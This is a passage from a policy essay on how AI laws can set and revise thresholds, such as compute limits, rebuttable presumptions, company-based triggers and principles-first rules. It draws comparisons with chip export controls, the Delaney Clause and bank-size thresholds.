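Nvidia then produced the H20, which scored 2,368. The H20 could read its memory faster than the H100, which is useful for running a trained model, and the revised rule did not limit memory speed. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence, and the company took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips and materials it could no longer use. The government relented that summer.

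A January 2026 rule allowed officials to consider applications for chips below 21,000 in processing performance, more than four times the original limit, if the chips' memory speed was also below a set figure and sellers met further conditions, including independent testing. The numbers now determine which applications officials will consider case by case.

Each revision closed the gap that Nvidia had just used, and Nvidia then found another property that the limits did not cover. An AI developer could similarly end a training run at 9 × 10^25 operations. But Nvidia stood to lose billions of dollars in sales, while the duties in California's SB 53 cost a large developer far less. The chip case is therefore better evidence about strict AI rules, such as bans or licences, than about a duty to publish documents.

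### A ban that grew stricter without amendment

Congress added the Delaney Clause to American food law in 1958. It bans any amount of a food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. Chemists at the time could usually detect substances at parts per million. Within a few decades they could often detect them at parts per billion or less, so the ban came to cover traces that nobody could have found in 1958.

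In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court considered the matching clause for colourings. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to allow the dye Orange No. 17 because it estimated the lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion. The court held that the clause allowed no exception, however small the risk. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and instead required "a reasonable certainty" of no harm for them, replacing a rule with a standard. The clause still covers other additives, and in January 2025 the FDA relied on it to withdraw approval for Red No. 3, a dye that had caused tumours in male rats through a process the agency did not believe occurred in humans.

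An AI law could tighten in the same way if it covered every model that gave any help with a weapon. As testers got better at drawing out what models can do, the law would cover more models, including some whose help made no practical difference.

### The size of a bank

After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter supervision on American banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Critics said the threshold covered regional banks whose failure would not threaten the financial system. In May 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which of the stricter requirements to apply to banks above $100 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve chose lighter requirements for most of those banks.

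Silicon Valley Bank had about $57 billion in assets at the end of 2018 and about $209 billion at the end of 2022. It failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew $42 billion. The Federal Reserve's review, led by its vice chair Michael Barr, blamed the bank's managers, the Fed's own supervisors and the weaker requirements. According to the review, the bank's easily sold assets in December 2022 were about 9 percent below what the earlier liquidity rule would have required.

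Defenders of the 2018 law reply that the bank lost money when rising interest rates lowered the value of its government-backed bonds, which the liquidity rule treats as safe. They also doubt that a modestly larger reserve would have survived withdrawals of $42 billion in a day. Supervisors had already found many of the problems, and 31 of their findings were still open when the bank failed. A visible shortfall might have forced the bank to raise money months earlier, though nobody can test this.

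The higher threshold was only part of the cause, because the Federal Reserve could have applied stricter requirements to a bank of that size and chose not to. After the change, those requirements no longer applied automatically, so officials had to notice that a bank had nearly quadrupled in size in four years and act on it.

The table counts each line's life until officials or Congress changed its number, unit or coverage.

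| Line | Risk it stood for | Life before revision | How it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer speed in MTOPS | Foreign military use of fast computers | 4 months to 4 years for each number; nearly 15 years for the unit | Outdated; buyers could also avoid it with clusters |
| Computer speed in weighted teraflops | Same | 6 years at most for the first number | Outdated |
| Chip limits of October 2022 | Chinese military use of advanced AI | 1 year | Avoided, by the A800 and H800 |
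| Chip limits of October 2023 | Same | 18 months, until the H20 needed a licence | Avoided, by the H20 |
| Delaney Clause | Cancer from food additives | 38 years for pesticide residues; still in force for other additives | Made stricter by better measurement |
| $50 billion in bank assets | A bank failure that spreads through the financial system | 8 years | Outdated, according to its critics; others say the new line was too high |

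## Legal designs that combine fixed lines with expert judgment

Congress took 38 years to remove pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause, because only a new law could change it. Legislators can avoid such delays by writing statutes that let experts adjust a fixed line, or make exceptions to it, while it stays in force. Lawmakers and scholars have devised several ways to do this for AI. These designs need experts at different times and fail in different ways when experts are missing.

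### A presumption that developers can contest

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* (text as of July 2026). Training a model with more than 10^25 operations creates a rebuttable presumption that it has high impact capabilities, which stands unless the developer proves otherwise.

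The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The test behind the numerical threshold is therefore a standard that compares each model with the most advanced ones. The European Commission does not read it as a fixed level of ability, so the same model could belong in the class if its developer notified the Commission this year, but not two years from now.

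The European Commission's *Article 52* lets a developer argue in its notification that its model, "exceptionally", does not present systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines put the burden of proof on the developer. It should supply test results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished, and the Commission strongly advises it to describe the model's design, size, training data and training methods as well. Officials then decide whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question, considering how far the training compute exceeds the threshold. A developer whose model took 1.2 × 10^25 operations and scored well below the leading models would have a fair chance. Before refusing, officials must send the developer a draft decision and hear its reply, and they must give reasons whichever way they decide.

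The developer's duties continue while officials consider its arguments, so it can't delay them by making weak ones. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it notifies the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and officials can then reverse the decision.

A developer cannot avoid this classification by pointing to its safeguards. If a model could explain how to make a pathogen but refuses to, the Commission still regards it as posing the risk, and treats the refusals as part of how the developer must manage that risk. This seems sensible because users sometimes find ways around refusals. It also lets officials classify a model without first judging how good its safeguards are.

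The arrangement saves officials time because developers do the first analysis, and only for models they think worth contesting. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 models cross the threshold in a year, developers contest four, and officials need 15 days to examine each challenge. Officials would spend 60 days, compared with 300 if they classified every model themselves. The saving shrinks as the threshold ages, because more models cross it without being among the most advanced. If 60 models crossed it and developers contested 40, officials would spend 600 days a year on challenges. Raising the threshold would take only the 90 days assumed earlier for a revision.

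Models below the threshold are harder for officials to deal with. The European Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. The criteria include the number of parameters, the training data, test results and the number of users. The Commission says that a model's autonomy or its use of tools can also be decisive. The developer's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after any refusal.

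Officials have to find the dangerous models that the threshold misses and collect the evidence themselves, whereas developers will correct, at their own expense, many of the cases where it wrongly covers a model. The Commission has stronger powers over a developer that crossed the threshold without reporting it. It can designate the model, apply the duties from the moment the model first qualified, and impose a fine.

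More is public about how the Commission has prepared to use these powers than about how it has used them. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) reports that the Commission's research arm published six studies in October 2025, covering compute thresholds, safety tests and the number of people a model reaches. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an internal document lowered the priority of the criteria for designating models for 2026. The Commission could still designate models under the basic criteria already in the Act, but the change suggests that more detailed criteria would have to wait.

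The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk. Readers will not be able to tell from the list how often developers successfully argue that a model does not belong in the class, because the list will omit those models as well as the ones that never crossed the threshold.

Legislators could design exemptions that take less work to administer than the EU's. In comments on the draft expert report of the Joint California Policy Working Group, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) suggest releasing a model from some requirements if it has fallen out of use, or if it has been deployed for months without materially contributing to a particular risk. The developer could certify this itself, or an outside body or the regulator could decide. A clerk could confirm from usage records that a model had fallen out of use, but experts would have to judge whether it had contributed to a risk. Letting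 developers certify that judgment themselves would save the agency time only if it left their answers unchecked.

### Revising the number on a schedule

Individual exceptions do not fix a threshold that is wrong for most models. The AI Act therefore requires the Commission to change the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and lets it add capability tests. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, says officials should consult scientists, industry and civil society. It sets no date for changing the threshold. The July 2026 text still set the threshold at 10^25, two years after the Act came into force.

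California set a date but gave its officials less power. The Department of Technology can only recommend a new number, so even a correct recommendation could have no effect.

In comments issued through the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, Arnold and Bernardo call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". They expect any threshold to become obsolete unless it is updated, because it will cover too much, too little or both. They identify three obstacles to updating. Companies worry about sudden changes, legislators worry that an agency will extend the law too far, and state agencies may lack the staff or knowledge to revise a definition well.

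For the first two obstacles, they recommend a predictable timetable, public notice and a clause stating the law's purpose. Such a clause might let an agency extend the law only to the most advanced models, or to models that substantially increase a named risk. It would also save the agency work. In the earlier example, the two possible corrections to a threshold differed by a factor of 144 because one assumed the legislature wanted to cover the leading models and the other assumed it wanted to cover a fixed level of danger. Technical analysis cannot show which the legislature wanted, so without a stated purpose the agency would have to guess.

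Lack of staff is harder to fix. Arnold and Bernardo want legislators to name a competent updater, give it data, money and access to experts, and let it act quickly between reviews. SB 53 follows some of this advice with its yearly review and stated goal. Arnold and Bernardo also wanted California to consider how closely a measure tracks risk and how easily developers can evade it, but SB 53's criteria concern only ease of measurement.

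An official in the department who knew how fast the compute needed for a dangerous ability was falling could work out a new threshold in minutes. But that rate is hard to obtain, since published estimates run from twofold to sixtyfold a year. Officials would also need to know which models below the threshold perform as well as those above it, and developers do not have to report their training compute. An understaffed department that cannot demand this information will depend on what companies choose to tell it, as the export-control officials did when they counted on ten companies to make a server that only one was making. With access to the data and a clear purpose, a few competent people could probably manage a yearly review.

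Legislators could also make the threshold change automatically if nobody does the review. At present it stays where it is. If the statute halved the threshold each year unless the department objected, three missed reviews would lower California's to 1.25 × 10^25. The law would then cover too many models, and their developers' complaints would at least draw attention to the missed reviews. This approach would suit light duties such as notification better than expensive ones.

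California considered a trigger that would update itself. An earlier version of SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to match the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the bill's drafters wanted to keep covering dangerous models as algorithms improved. But someone would have had to judge whether each model near the boundary met that test. The final bill replaced the comparison with a minimum training cost of $100 million and let a state agency set the compute figure from 2027. The cost figure would have stayed in the statute and, like the one New York later dropped, would have missed more models as computing got cheaper.

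*Legal Considerations* also describes a trigger that depends on what officials already know. The American law on toxic chemicals restricts the manufacture of any "new" substance, and a clerk can tell whether a substance is new by checking the Environmental Protection Agency's list of existing ones. An AI agency could similarly treat a model as a frontier model until officials understood models of its kind, and then remove it from that category. Each time the agency considered a removal, experts would have to decide how much understanding was enough.

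Federal agencies can revise definitions faster than Congress can amend statutes, but not always fast enough for AI. An agency usually has to publish a proposal, take comments, answer them and then wait 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. This can take from several months to several years, and White House review of economically important rules adds several months. If the whole process took 18 months and the compute needed to reach a given capability fell threefold a year, developers would need only a fifth as much compute by the time the new threshold took effect. An agency can skip steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did with the waiting period for its October 2023 chip rule, and Congress can shorten the process by statute.

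Judges may also overrule an agency's definition. In 2010 the Energy Department decided that the term "small electric motor" in an energy law covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. The court found the law ambiguous and accepted the department's reading because it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in *Loper Bright* (2024), so judges now decide the best reading themselves unless Congress has given the agency the job of defining the term. If a federal AI law didn't make clear whether an agency had that job, a judge could end up deciding what "frontier model" means.

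### Drawing the line around companies

An agency would have less revising to do if the trigger measured something that changed more slowly than AI models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose measuring the companies that build them. In their sample wording, the law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. (Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science and technology office.)

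Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators without technical training will find it easier to follow companies than models. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but was almost certainly too small to have taken 10^26 operations to train. Training methods were also changing. Developers had been expected to use about 1 percent of a model's training compute after pre-training, but by mid-2025 industry observers put the share at 10 to 20 percent. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that officials would have to decide whether to count compute used in failed runs or by models that keep learning after release.

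Some dangers come from how a developer runs its business rather than from any particular model. For example, it might guard a valuable algorithm badly or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. A company-based law could address these dangers directly. It could also require developers to report new dangerous abilities at regular intervals, so that nobody had to decide whether an updated model was legally a new one. And it would avoid a problem with capability triggers, which give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities in their own models.

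An agency would mostly need accountants and lawyers to apply such a trigger, and they are much easier to hire than people who can evaluate AI models. They would still face hard cases. Suppose a company buys $3 billion of chips that will last five years and uses them half the time for research. It has spent $1.5 billion on research this year if the law counts the full purchase price, but $300 million if it counts only one year's depreciation. The sample wording does not settle this. Given the experience with leases, legislators should expect companies near the line to choose the treatment that keeps them below it.

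A company might also divide its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat commonly controlled companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry.

The claim that a spending line would rarely need changing is less certain. If spending on the largest training runs triples each year, a company that kept pace would go from $100 million to $1 billion in about two years. The line would still cover the leading developers, but it would gradually reach companies that were no longer large compared with them. The $50 billion bank threshold, which was also based on company size, lasted eight years.

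The most serious weakness of Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger is that small companies could one day build dangerous models. They accept that the trigger would then be inadequate on its own and that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They would still want special rules for the leading companies, where new dangers are likely to appear first. In 2025, Arnold and Bernardo preferred training-compute thresholds to developer-level ones because they considered training compute the best available measure that was both verifiable and correlated with risk. They accepted that using more compute to run a model can improve its results, but noted that when two models run on the same amount, the one with more training tends to do better.

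A law can also combine a compute threshold with a financial one, as SB 53 does for its heavier duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan call a mixed design a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps some of the problems of counting compute. Anthropic wants the American threshold lowered to 10^25 operations and has proposed combining it with a test of revenue or research spending. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that this proposal would reach smaller firms.

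Sacks would be right if the law tested only compute, because many modest companies could afford a run of 10^25 operations, which cost only about $7 million even at 2024 prices. The financial test would have to exclude them, and whether it did would depend on the dollar figures. With a high enough limit, the lower compute threshold would mainly add efficient models from rich companies. Counting research spending as well as revenue would also close the gap that SB 53 leaves for well-funded young companies. Sacks could fairly call some of them small, but a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on research can afford to write a safety framework.

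### Starting with principles and writing rules later

All of these triggers leave open what a covered developer must do. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that policymakers begin with broad principles, such as requiring frontier systems to be safe and secure, and write more specific rules as safety practices mature. Some requirements could be rules from the start. Regulators and outside bodies would closely supervise how developers applied the principles, and governments would urgently build up their own expertise.

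Starting with a standard and writing the rule later can save work, as the earlier invented figures show. A standard takes 60 days to write, and the first ten cases take 31 days each. Suppose that experience with those cases halves the time needed to write a good rule, from 600 days to 300. If the next 40 cases then take one day each, the total is 710 days. A rule that was right from the beginning would have taken 650 days for the same 50 cases, but if the drafters got it wrong and had to start again after ten cases, the total would be 1,250. Starting with the standard therefore takes less time on average if the chance of a wrong first rule is above 10 percent, and for safety practices as new as those in AI the chance is probably much higher.

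However, the agency would need 310 of those days for its first ten cases, when it is likely to have the fewest experts. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise but are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules. Their recommendation depends heavily on this assumption, which is plausible because recognizing a poor test is easier than designing a good one. But even METR needed a developer's help to review one section of one report, and a new agency would do worse.

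They want close supervision because they assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. They also assume that developers can cope with some legal uncertainty. If these assumptions are wrong, they say, a law with more rules might be better.

Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that when governments pass broad requirements and nobody turns them into specific ones, companies write the standards that officials later judge them by. The AI Act set general requirements for the accuracy and human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or border control. Independent bodies were supposed to write the technical standards by August 2025 but missed the deadline. In the meantime, a system's provider had to decide for itself what counted as accurate enough and record its reasons. If the system later harmed someone, a court with no other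 benchmark would probably begin with that record.

American employment law suggests that the specifications for a legal standard can remain unfinished for almost half a century, even as the technology changes. The law forbids hiring practices that produce unjustified racial or sexual disparities, but does not say how to measure them. Federal guidelines did so for written aptitude tests in 1978. Neither Congress nor the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has written equivalent specifications for hiring software that learns from data, and the companies using it are setting their own.

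The article's example of the harm that can follow comes from the Netherlands, where the tax authority used an algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. No published standard defined an acceptable error rate, so nothing forced a correction as the mistakes accumulated. Because the tax authority itself was using the algorithm, the case is better evidence that an outside benchmark is needed than that companies write rules in their own favour.

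These cases are compatible with the view of Schuett and colleagues, who would accept principles only with close supervision and growing expertise, but they show that governments often leave out the later steps. A Just Security article suggests asking whether a requirement lets a regulator judge a company against anything other than the company's own choices. SB 53 largely fails this test because it lets developers choose their own capability thresholds. The article recommends that technical and legal staff write provisions together, rather than having one group review the other's draft.

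For general-purpose models, the EU's approach falls between a principle and a rule. The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risk, and a code of practice sets out specific measures for doing so. According to the European Commission, companies that have not signed the code can instead report how they intend to comply. The code therefore gives officials a benchmark for other approaches without forbidding them, but officials still need expertise to tell a good alternative from one that is merely convenient for the company.

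A legislature could reduce the risk that a transition from standards to rules is left unfinished by setting a date for the first rules and naming the requirements they should cover. If five of six developers already had outsiders test their models before release, an agency could make that a rule without much original research. It would still have to consider whether the five did it because it worked or because it was cheap.

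### Replacing both with machine prediction

In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), the law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predicted that legislators would eventually not need to choose between the two. Legislators would set a goal, and machines would turn it into a specific command for each situation, which Casey and Niblett call a micro-directive. Stanko's Camaro might have displayed a legal speed calculated from the road, the weather, the traffic and the state of his brakes. He would have known exactly what the law required, as under a rule, and the limit would have suited the circumstances, as under a standard.

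The prediction is most plausible where cases are numerous and people learn quickly what happened in each. Driving is like this, since a machine could learn from millions of trips and crashes. But five bank failures were too few for Haldane and Madouros's model, and a machine that had to predict which AI models will cause a catastrophe would have no past AI catastrophes to learn from.

Someone would also have to state the goal precisely enough for a machine to calculate how best to meet it. Officials can set a speed limit that balances travel time against deaths without saying how many minutes are worth a life. A machine calculating the best speed would need that figure. Legislators can leave the question to juries by passing a vague standard, and many would probably prefer to.

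A command that arrives at the moment of decision may also come too late for an AI developer, which has to know months before a training run which safeguards it will need. A driver, by contrast, can slow down when the speed limit shown on the dashboard changes. And if the system updated its predictions as new data came in, a developer that followed its advice in March might be in breach by June.

The agency would still need experts to check the machine's predictions. The Dutch tax authority could easily generate predictions about every family's claim, but it lacked a reliable way to notice that they were wrong. The problem is harder for AI because the few companies that could build a good predictor of dangerous models are mostly the ones whose models it would assess.

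A more modest version of the idea could help a small agency sooner. AI tools might read developers' safety frameworks, check whether reported chip numbers match reported compute, or mark test answers. Suppose they cut the time needed to decide a case under the standard from 31 expert-days to 5, while a case under the rule still took one. The rule would then break even at 135 cases instead of 18, which would favour the standard. But if the tools also cut the time needed to draft either one to a sixth, the rule would break even at 23 cases, close to the original 18. AI tools therefore weaken the case for rules only if they speed up deciding cases more than drafting laws, and nobody yet knows whether they will.

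The table shows when each design needs expert time, and how it is likely to fail if nobody provides it.

| Design | When officials write the law | When they decide cases | Afterwards | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption that developers can contest | Experts choose the number | Experts examine each challenge and each proposed designation | Experts search for dangerous models below the line | Officials miss models that nobody notifies |
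| Scheduled revision | Experts choose the first number | Clerks decide most cases | Experts return at every review | Nobody does the review, or companies supply all the evidence |
| Trigger based on the company | Officials need little AI expertise | Accountants decide borderline cases | Officials adjust the figure occasionally | Small companies build dangerous models |
| Principles first, rules later | Officials need fewer experts | Experts judge every early case | Experts turn practice into rules | Officials never write the rules, so developers' own documents become the standard |
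| Machine prediction | Legislators state a precise goal; experts build and test the system | The machine decides most cases | Experts keep checking its predictions | The system has no record of outcomes to learn from |
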